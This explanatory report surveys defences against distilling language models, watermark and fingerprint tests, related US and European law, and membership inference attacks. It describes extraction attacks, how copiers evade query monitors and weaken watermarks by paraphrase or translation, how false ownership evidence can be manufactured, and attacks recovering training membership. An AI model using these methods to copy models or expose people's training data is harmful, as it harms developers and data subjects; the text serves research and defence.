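Most of these tests assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains equally on every answer. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, instead treat copying as a game in which the provider alters the answers, within a limit on how far they may depart from the originals, and the copier then decides how much to learn from each one. The copier's best choice is to weight each answer in proportion to exp(ηv), where v measures how much the answer would help the student model and η sets how selective the copier is. A copier can estimate v by checking whether training on the answer would lower the student's loss on a separate set of problems.

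The same analysis gave them a cheaper defence, called Product of Experts, which draws each token with a probability proportional to:

(target's probability)^(1−γ) × (proxy's probability)^γ

If the target gives two tokens 80% and 20%, the proxy gives them 40% and 60%, and γ is 0.5, the result is 62% and 38%. The target gives up some of its lead over the proxy, and with it some of what a student could learn. These are the results on school mathematics problems:

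| Defence | Target's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, chosen weights | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Against the copier who chose weights, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score by only 5 points and the target's by about the same, while nearly tripling the time needed to write an answer. In a language model's ratings, Product of Experts also left more traces that a reader could check step by step. The real leak may be larger, because this copier sent no extra queries and did not edit the traces.

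Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues argued in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (June 2026) that a claim about a defence means little without a description of the copier. They want that description to include the copier's query budget (the number of requests it can make), its data budget (the number of different questions it has) and what the interface allows. A copier with 5,000 questions and 10,000 queries can ask again when an answer is bad, but one with 5,000 questions and only 5,000 queries must skip a question for every repeat.

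Researchers tested antidistillation sampling with 5,231 questions. Deleting repetitive passages from the traces, which required no extra queries, lifted the student model above its untrained accuracy at all five strengths of the defence they considered usable. At the three weakest, doubling the number of queries almost restored the accuracy the student would have had without the defence. When the interface let the copier supply the first word of the reply, the student gained about 5 points more.

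A provider can't easily rule out extra queries, because a defence that makes some answers wrong gives honest customers a reason to ask again too. If a defended model is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer who needs a correct answer will ask 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times on average. Libon and colleagues argue that a fair test should allow the copier at least that many attempts per question. Their copier could tell which answers were wrong, which is easy with school mathematics but harder with an essay.

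*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, considers a copier who continues training the student with reinforcement learning after distillation. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The researchers applied antidistillation sampling at strengths that cut the target's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with one trained on unaltered traces, and they did better than a student trained without distillation.

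This is likely because the student needs only a range of approaches that sometimes work, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen the ones that succeed. The harm from the strongest setting lasted, but few customers would pay for a target that had lost 86% of its accuracy. The experiment used a student with only half a billion parameters and covered only mathematics. It did not test DOGe or trace rewriting, which may withstand reinforcement learning better.

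A provider can alter answers only in suspicious sessions, so that most customers receive unaltered ones. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) add mentions of obscure topics, such as obsolete medical theories, to these answers to lead an automated copier to waste queries on them. This lowered the copies' agreement with the target by 6.2% on average, without reducing accuracy for honest users. The method works best against copiers who base each question on the previous answer, and a copier can delay it by spreading queries over many sessions.

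### Marks that pass to a student

A statistical watermark is a pattern of word choices that readers don't notice but a test can detect. In a common version, the service uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary, known as the green list, and adds 2 to the logit of every green token. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 25%, this raises it to 71%. When one token is almost certain to come next, the bonus rarely changes which token is chosen.

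A student trained on enough of this text can learn some of the preference for green tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues described this inheritance in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). To look for it, the owner has the suspected copy write some text and uses the key to count the green tokens. If there are k of them among n tokens, the p-value is the probability of finding at least that many by chance:

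p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here γ is the green share of the vocabulary, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens out of n. With γ = 0.25, chance alone would make about 250 of 1,000 tokens green. Finding 270 gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is weak evidence, while finding 300 gives about 0.0002. The formula assumes that each token is independent evidence, so a tester must count a repeated phrase only once.

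Ma and colleagues tried a different kind of mark. In 10% of traces, their rewriting model inserts a statement that links a secret trigger to a chosen reply. The owner later asks the suspected copy about the trigger and checks for that reply. They compared this with four older methods, using 20 test questions and three kinds of student:

| Mark | Target's accuracy | Marked copies detected | Unmarked models flagged |
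|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | – | – |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 89% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Hidden signal in the probabilities | 69% | 4–8% | 7–16% |
| Bonus for selected tokens | 71% | 0–88% | 0–1% |
| Message inserted directly | 89% | 52–100% | 0–2% |
| Trigger added by rewriting | 91% | 99–100% | 0–2% |

The synonym test caught every copy only because it flagged almost everything. The token bonus (the green-list method) lowered the target's accuracy by 18 points and left a detectable mark in only one of the three students. That student was a Qwen model, like the target. The other two were Llama models, which divide text into different tokens, and this may be why they didn't inherit the pattern.

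The trigger worked best and survived when the copier paraphrased the traces, but the copier didn't know what to look for. Honest customers would also find an irrelevant statement in one in ten traces.

### Fingerprints and dataset inference

An owner can also test for copying without changing any answers. In a fingerprint test, the owner puts the same questions to the target, the suspected copy and some unrelated models, then compares their answers. The best questions are those the target gets wrong in unusual ways, because good models tend to give the same correct answers whether or not one is a copy of another. The simplest score is the share of questions on which a model's answer matches the target's. A high score is evidence of copying only if copies reliably score higher than unrelated models.

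Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced in 2021, tests whether a suspected copy carries traces of the target's private training data. The owner takes records that the target trained on and similar records that it didn't, and measures how confidently the suspected copy handles each group. A copy trained on the target's answers can inherit some of the target's extra confidence on the training records. If the average difference is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.02, the difference is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.006. The method fails if the two groups differ in some other way. It can also implicate an innocent developer who trained on the same records, so it works poorly when the data came from the public internet.

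### Six attacks and ten defences

Developers usually test a defence against one or two attacks they chose themselves. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared six attacks under the same conditions, mostly with 1,000 queries each. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy in the table is the average over six tests. Similarity measures how closely the student's answers match the target's after 1,000 queries, from about 0 for unrelated text to 1 for identical text.

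| Attack | What the student learns from | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Preferring the target's answers to its own | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | The target's full answers | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Short answers extracted from the target's text | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Answers to follow-up questions | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.349 |
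| LoRD | Comparing its own attempts with the target's answers | – | 57.4% | – | 0.289 |
| GAD | Fooling a model that tries to tell it from the target | – | 55.8% | – | 0.148 |

The top three are nearly tied on accuracy, and QEDKS ranks first on similarity. GAD has the lowest average but the best score on school mathematics, 86.1%. Its answers are very repetitive, with 56% of four-word sequences repeating earlier ones.

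The benchmark doesn't report the student's accuracy before copying, so it doesn't show that any attack improved the student. The student probably had most of its 61% accuracy before copying, because it was already a capable assistant and using 100 times as many queries barely changed the result for SeqKD.

This also makes the defence results harder to interpret, because a defence can't take away an ability that copying never added. For these tests, Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B, a model without assistant training, as the student. The table shows how much each defence changed the student's accuracy, in percentage points:

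| Attack | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Antidistillation sampling helped somewhat against QEDKS but did not help against SODA. Without a defence, the QEDKS student scored 63.3% and the other two students scored about 58%, so QEDKS may have taught its student something that the defence could remove. Trace rewriting lowered every score, but by far less than the 61.3% that Ma and colleagues reported.

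The success of query monitoring depended just as much on the attack. The MMD test detected every batch of QEDKS queries but no SeqKD batches. The SEAT detector also flagged all the QEDKS batches, but only 5% of the SeqKD ones. PRADA detected none of the QEDKS batches and wrongly flagged one of the four benign batches.

The marks were unreliable too. Of the three watermarks tested, one usually left no signal in the students, and another left signals too small to be useful. The third, the radioactivity test, gave a p-value of 0.324 for a marked SeqKD copy and 0.355 for an unmarked one. For SODA, the unmarked copy looked more suspicious, with a p-value of 0.028 compared with 0.177 for the marked copy.

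The fingerprint test, DuFFin, used 508 multiple-choice questions. The untrained student agreed with the target on 27.8% of them and the SeqKD copy agreed on 25.2%, so copying made the student slightly less like the target by this measure. An unrelated Mistral model scored 36.0%, and Qwen's own assistant version of the student scored 70.5%. The test would have ranked a random copy above a random model from the comparison group only 17% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

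Liu and colleagues rewrote watermarked answers before training SeqKD students on them. With the radioactivity watermark, translating the answers into French and back reduced the student's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6% and its similarity to the target from 0.377 to 0.088. Paraphrasing them lowered accuracy by only 2 points but cut similarity to 0.173. The p-value rose from 0.309 to 0.797 after translation and to 0.528 after paraphrasing, but even 0.309 was not evidence of copying, so there was no clear mark to remove. The evidence that rewriting damages the copies is stronger, and a copier who rewrites answers this way may lose much of their value.

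### False claims of ownership

A test that flags innocent models can harm other developers. In the October benchmark, the radioactivity test gave a p-value of 0.000000026 for a QEDKS copy that had trained only on unmarked answers. A valid test would give such a model a p-value that low about once in 38 million tries. Some assumption behind the test must have failed, perhaps because the model's text repeated itself. An owner who saw only that p-value would feel certain that the copy had trained on watermarked text.

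Testing many models also produces false accusations. An owner who checks 100 independent models and accepts any p-value below 0.01 should expect to accuse one of them by chance. The owner can reduce this risk by setting a stricter threshold in advance and running the same test on models known to be unrelated.

These precautions assume an honest accuser. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how a dishonest one can manufacture evidence. The accuser searches for slightly altered inputs that cause many independently trained models to make the same mistake, then presents those mistakes as a private fingerprint. Because such inputs often work on models the accuser has never seen, the accuser can register them before the innocent developer's model exists. An early date on the evidence therefore doesn't prove copying, and someone else needs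 to check how the accuser made the inputs.

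## What the law protects in a model and in its training data

An owner who can prove that a rival copied a model still has to show that the copying broke a law. Most of the laws that might apply predate the sale of access to language models, so developers have to rely on general rules about trade secrets, copyright, contracts and computer access. The examples below come mainly from the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

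### Trade secrets and bulk querying

An owner suing under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 must show that the information is valuable because competitors don't know it, that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that someone misappropriated it, usually by acquiring it through improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery and misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering. A commercial model's hidden parameters easily meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because studying a product's behaviour by using it looks a lot like reverse engineering.

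*Compulife v. Newman* is a useful analogy. Compulife keeps a database of life insurers' prices and lets the public get free quotes from it on a website. A hacker working for a competitor ran a program that requested a quote for every possible combination of customer details in two postal areas, and collected more than 43 million quotes in four days. The first trial judge saw nothing improper in this because anyone could have requested any of those quotes.

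In 2020, a federal appeals court disagreed. It reasoned that Compulife had invited people to request as many quotes as they could by hand, but a program can collect far more, and taking so much of the database might be improper even though each quote was public. A second trial found that the competitor had misappropriated the trade secret, and the appeals court upheld that finding in 2024.

A developer could argue that its model, like Compulife's database, is secret as a whole even though its individual answers are public. But the hacker obtained actual entries from the database, while a student model trained on a target's answers has its own parameters. The argument is strongest for attacks that recover the secret itself, such as Carlini and colleagues' extraction of the last layers of OpenAI models. It is weaker for distillation, because every paying customer sees what the model can do.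 Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs count as trade secrets.

The court's comparison with what a person could collect also fits these services poorly. Developers sell access for programs to use, and a campaign can spread its queries across so many accounts that each sends no more than a person could. A developer would probably do better to emphasize the false identities, since misrepresentation is an improper means under the Act.

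### Who owns the answers

Copyright gives developers little help. In the United States it protects only works with a human author, a rule that a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. If a customer asks a model to solve an equation, the solution probably has no author and therefore no copyright owner. The UK's 1988 copyright act instead gave rights in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for creating it, who could be the developer or the customer.

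OpenAI and Anthropic generally assign any rights they may have in an answer to the customer, so that businesses can safely use the text. This makes it awkward for the AI companies to sue later over copied answers.

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea or method. A rival who republished a model's answers might infringe someone's rights in the wording. It would be much harder to challenge a rival who used those answers to train a student model that solves equations and generates its own solutions. Copying the model's parameter file would raise a different question, but a copier who only sends queries never has that file.

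### Broken promises

A contract claim fits copying through queries better because it doesn't depend on whether the answers are secret or anyone owns them. The developer has to prove that the customer agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. For example, a customer who uses the answers to train a competing model breaks terms that forbid it.

But a contract normally binds only the people who made it. When a reseller opens an account and sells the conversations to an AI company, that company may never have agreed to the developer's terms. If a company's own staff open accounts under false names, the developer has to prove who they work for, calculate its loss, and find a court that can make a foreign company pay.

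Copyright law can also defeat a contract claim. The lyrics website Genius hid a watermark in its transcriptions by alternating straight and curly apostrophes to spell "red handed" in Morse code. It found the watermark in lyrics that Google displayed, and sued Google for breaking its terms of service. In 2022, a federal appeals court dismissed the claim because Genius was trying to control the copying of lyrics, which copyright law governs, and the copyright belonged to songwriters and publishers. An AI developer enforcing its own terms could argue that a promise not to train a competing model goes beyond a promise not to copy text. US courts disagree about when that kind of argument succeeds.

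### Unauthorized access

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a license plate had not violated this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though the search broke department rules. By the same reasoning, a customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a competing model on the original model's answers has probably broken a contract but not committed computer fraud.

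The developer has a stronger case once it has shut the customer out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A copier who returns under a new name after a ban is in a similar position. The case is harder against someone who hides their location to get past a regional restriction but has never been banned.

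Compulife also brought a computer-access claim under Florida law and lost it because its public website had no barrier such as a password. The same bulk querying could therefore be an improper way to acquire a trade secret without being unauthorized access. AI services do require accounts, and Just Security argues that the federal computer-access law applies more directly than trade secret law when copiers use fraudulent credentials. It adds that US prosecutors would struggle to enforce charges against people in China.

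### Is a model a copy of the works it learned from?

Developers also face copyright claims from the people whose work they used. Copying a book to train a model may infringe copyright, and so may the trained model itself if its parameters still contain the book. Two European courts reached different results in November 2025 on whether the model itself infringes.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the organization that collects royalties for songwriters in Germany sued over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in reply to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from their training data as a whole without storing particular texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The Munich court rejected both arguments. It held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this made the parameters a copy, even though the parameters are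 numbers that produce the text only with a certain probability.

German law allows people to copy works to analyse text and data. The court accepted that this exception can cover preparing a training set, but found that it does not cover keeping the lyrics in the model, because that goes beyond analysis and harms the songwriters' ability to earn money from their work. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps.

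In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the generator's outputs. The remaining copyright question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by making the trained model available there.

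The London judge held that something intangible, such as a downloaded model, can be an infringing copy, but only if it has contained a copy of the work at some point. She found that Stable Diffusion's parameters never had. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over early versions of the model that sometimes added Getty's watermark to generated pictures. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal her ruling on infringing copies.

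The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the model in the Munich case had output song lyrics, while Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion doesn't store its photographs. If a model reproduced whole lyrics, an English court would have different facts to consider, though it might still read the law more narrowly than the Munich court did. For developers, evidence of memorization can turn a dispute about training into a dispute about the model itself. An order against the model is harder to obey, since developers can't simply delete one song from billions of parameters.

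US courts have focused on whether the copying was *fair use*, an exception that depends partly on the copying's purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle the piracy claims. In the same week as the *Bartz* ruling, another judge ruled for Meta but said that authors with better evidence that AI-written books were hurting their sales might often win.

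### When a model contains personal data

A patient whose records trained a hospital's classifier has no copyright in the facts they contain, such as a temperature of 39 degrees. In Europe, however, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the patient rights over data that relates to them, including a right to have it deleted in some circumstances. Whether those rights apply to the trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data.

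The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gave a test in *Opinion 28/2024*. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A developer who wants to treat one as anonymous has to show that two probabilities are insignificant:

- the probability that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model
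- the probability that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they were trying to

The assessment must cover all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board tells regulators to examine how the developer chose and cleaned the data, how it trained the model, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. The hospital's nine parameters, fitted to thousands of patients, would probably pass, but a language model that gives a private person's phone number in reply to an ordinary question would fail.

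Hamburg's privacy regulator had taken a different view earlier in 2024. It argued that a language model's parameters contain fragments of language and the relationships between them, but no personal data as such, so people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The Board's approach seems better suited to models that repeat their training data. But under that approach, a model that counts as anonymous today could lose that status when someone publishes a better attack.

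The Board says that a developer's unlawful use of personal data in training can affect whether later use of the model is lawful. A company that deploys someone else's model should make an appropriate check of how the developer trained it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation, although the regulator can still punish the original violation.

The United States has no equivalent general law, but regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos. The company had misled users about how it used the photos.

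### Bills, sanctions and the Entity List

The difficulty of suing companies in China has led developers' supporters to look to the US government. U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced as H.R. 8283 on April 15, would create a legal definition of a "model extraction attack". It covers the unauthorized extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model, if the person sending the queries does any of the following:

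- gets around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to train another model

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from evidence such as their volume, timing and coordination, although honest customers sometimes produce the same patterns.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of State would have to finish assessing which foreign companies had carried out attacks. The State Department would also publish a list of attackers. The president could then freeze the attackers' property in the United States, but wouldn't have to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that this discretion is useful because the government could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stops copying.

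As introduced, the bill also requires officials to vote on adding attackers to the *Entity List*. US suppliers need a license to send covered goods, software or technology to companies on this list, and the government often presumes that it will refuse the license. The vote is required only for attacks after the first assessment. Officials could sanction companies for the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, but they would not have to vote on listing them for those campaigns alone.

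The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). The vote on an amended version was 43 to 0, and The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), shows it still waiting for a vote of the full House. Huizenga also proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026). The model-theft bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

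A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the US standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

The US government can add a company to the Entity List without a new law if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. An interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By mid-October the government had listed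 nobody for distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

Some of the accused companies have appeared on the list for reasons other than copying. The government added Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. In November 2026 it added Apex, a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied diverting restricted chips and promised to fight the decision (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026). *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the official reason as a significant risk of diverting advanced chips.

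A listing might not achieve much anyway. Just Security notes that Chinese companies also access American computing power through data centers in other countries, and that some listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks.

### The charge of inconsistency

American developers trained their models on other people's books, articles and pictures, mostly without asking, but now object when other companies train on their models' answers. After Anthropic's February accusations, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, reports that critics and plaintiffs have made the same complaint about the industry.

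If training on someone's work without permission is acceptable because a model only learns from it, then training on a model's answers should be acceptable for the same reason. The argument may be even stronger for a model's answers, which, unlike a novel, often have no author or copyright.

The best reply is that the developers object to how the copiers got the answers. A person can believe that anyone may learn from a library book and still object to someone who gets a library card under a false name and breaks the library's rules. Whoever opened the false accounts in the alleged campaigns against Claude had to accept terms that forbade this use. An author whose book a developer bought and scanned can't make the same complaint.

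This reply is sound, but a developer who uses it has to treat other people's terms as binding too. Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books, and Just Security acknowledges that American companies often scraped websites in ways that may have broken the sites' terms. Authors also had less opportunity than developers to set terms, because a novelist can't make each reader open an account.

The reply also doesn't cover everyone who trains on a model's answers. Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, which required no false accounts. A developer who defends training on public web pages has little ground to object to that. The bill in Congress also goes further than the reply, because breaking the terms would be enough, even without deception. A French university that opened an account under its own name and trained a rival chatbot in breach of those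 terms could count as an attacker.

Just Security defends government action on a different ground, national security, arguing that the United States has an interest in keeping these abilities away from China's military regardless of how American companies got their training data. That may justify sanctions, but it doesn't answer the charge of inconsistency. It also gives the government no reason to favor the developers when a company in a friendly country does the copying, or when an author is the one complaining.

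## Testing whether a record was in the training data

A novelist who sues an AI developer may first have to show that her book was in the training data. A regulator checking whether a hospital's model is anonymous has to ask whether someone could find out that a particular patient's records were in the training data. Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so in both cases the evidence may have to come from the model's answers.

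Membership inference uses a statistical test to decide whether a record was in the training data. The tester has the complete record and starts by assuming that it was not in the data (the null hypothesis). They query the model and reject this assumption if the answers would be very unlikely from a model trained without the record. The *true-positive rate* is the share of training records that the test correctly identifies, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of other records that it wrongly identifies as training records.

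The test reveals only whether a record was in the training data, but that can be enough to reveal a diagnosis, as with the HIV clinic's model. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, distinguish this harm from what a model reveals about people in general. A model that shows that a certain rash usually means a certain disease reveals something about everyone with the rash, including people whose records were not in the training data. No useful medical model can avoid this. Membership inference measures the extra risk to people when a developer trains a model on their data.

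### The first attack on machine learning models

Models are often more confident on records they were trained on. To learn to recognize this difference, Shokri and colleagues trained *shadow models*, which imitate the target. They knew which records each shadow model had trained on, so they could train a classifier to distinguish its answers on those records from its answers on others. They then ran the classifier on the target's answers. An attacker with no suitable data can generate some by starting with a random record and keeping any change that raises the target's confidence.

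They tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's services had built from 10,000 shoppers' purchase records. Half of the test records were in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's. When the shadow models were trained on artificial data, the median accuracy against Google's model was still 90%.

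They also attacked a Google model that predicted which procedure a Texas hospital patient had undergone. For half of the 100 procedures, more than 70% of the records that the attack labeled as training data were in the training set. The model's predictions were correct for 66% of its training records but only 51% of new ones. Such a gap is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training records that don't apply to other people.

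### The likelihood-ratio attack

A low loss is weak evidence of membership because some records are easy for any model. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested a rule that labeled a picture a member whenever an image classifier's loss on it was low. The rule was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable.

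Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, measures how easy each record is. The attacker trains many reference models, half of them with the record and half without, and fits a bell curve to each group's losses on it. The attacker then queries the target and compares how well the two curves explain its loss:

ratio = height of the "with" curve at the observed loss / height of the "without" curve there

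Suppose the loss averages 1.0 with the record and 1.5 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.25. The target's loss is 0.9, which is 0.4 standard deviations below the first average and 2.4 below the second. The height of a bell curve *z* standard deviations from its center is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so:

ratio = e^(−0.4²/2) / e^(−2.4²/2) = e^2.8 ≈ 16

Real losses don't follow a bell curve, so LiRA makes the same comparison with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) instead, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct label.

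A ratio of 16 can still leave membership unlikely, depending on how likely it was to begin with. If 1% of the people the attacker is checking were in the training data, the evidence raises the odds from 1:99 to about 16:99, which is a probability of only 14%. If half of them were in the data, the same loss would give a probability of 94%.

An attacker who checks many people therefore needs a very low false-positive rate. The table applies the two curves above to 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data:

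| Call a record a member if its loss is below | False-positive rate | Members found | Non-members accused | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 10% | 76 | 990 | 7% |
| 0.92 | 1% | 37 | 99 | 27% |
| 0.73 | 0.1% | 14 | 10 | 58% |

Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The test in the table has an AUC of 0.92, yet at two of the three thresholds, most of the records it labels as members are not members. This is why Carlini and colleagues argued for reporting how many members an attack finds at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

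By that standard, LiRA found 8.4% of members on a common set of small pictures, while the method of Shokri and colleagues found 0.3%. Their overall accuracies were similar, at 63.8% and 59.6%. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new records to its loss on training records. A developer can calculate that ratio without running an attack. Differential privacy, covered in a later section, limits how well any such test can do.

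### Language models trained from scratch

Carlini and colleagues could train a reference model for small pictures in six minutes, but almost nobody can afford to train hundreds of large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured what LiRA could do for someone who paid the bill. They trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using over 20 billion tokens of web text. Each attack used 128 reference models. These are the results when models went through their training data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard amount:

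| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat chance at every model size, but never reached 0.7 when models went through their data only once. Repetition made members easier to find. A model with 44 million parameters scored 0.620 after one pass through its data and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Recovering documents word for word is a separate problem, and LiRA's scores did not predict which documents an attacker could recover.

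Hayes and colleagues knew the models' design, the training procedure and the pool of documents that the training data came from. An outsider would know less and should do worse against the same models. But today's commercial models are far larger, and Hayes and colleagues found that larger models leaked more when the amount of data was fixed. Their results therefore don't settle how exposed a commercial model is.

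Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment on OLMo 2, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes its training data and the order in which the model processed it. They matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the one-billion-parameter version, with the chosen documents swapped in. The institute's own model, trained on the same data except for the swapped documents, served as a nearly perfect reference model.

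The main test used 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document was new to the model and appeared once. In 85.4% of them, training raised the probability of the chosen document more than that of its partner. But the rise was small compared with the variation between documents. The AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the test found only 3.8% of members, or 8.8% when the researchers adjusted for the noise in each document's score. If 5% of the suspected documents were members, 17% of the unadjusted test's accusations would be correct. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs between about 0.52 and 0.57.

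Some documents were much easier to identify. With a separate threshold for each source, the test found 52% of short posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. It found 6% of papers that appeared once in the training data, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These repetition figures are rough because each of the higher repetition levels had only about 100 pairs.

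Banaei and colleagues found it far easier to test a collection than a single document. With thirteen matched pairs, they had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the chosen documents, at the usual 5% significance level. A newspaper could therefore test its archive more easily than a reporter could test one article. But the newspaper would need comparable articles that the model certainly hadn't trained on, as well as a good reference model. When the only reference was the public version of OLMo 2 from before this training stage, the same test needed 87 pairs.

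### Fine-tuned models

Attacks work much better after fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small, specialized dataset, often in several passes. The original model is often public, so an attacker can use it as a reference.

In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojevic and Cvejoski (2026) score a text using only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. At each position, they measure how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases, so changes of +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1 give a score of 7. A high score suggests that the model was trained on the text, since training raises the probability of the correct token even where the model still guesses wrong.

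After GPT-2 was fine-tuned for three passes over a set of encyclopedia articles, this method found 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. The results depended heavily on the type of fine-tuning. On news articles, the method found 82.6% of members when all of GPT-2's parameters were adjusted, but only 1.5% with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of new ones. For the larger Llama-2, it found 99.0% with full fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA.

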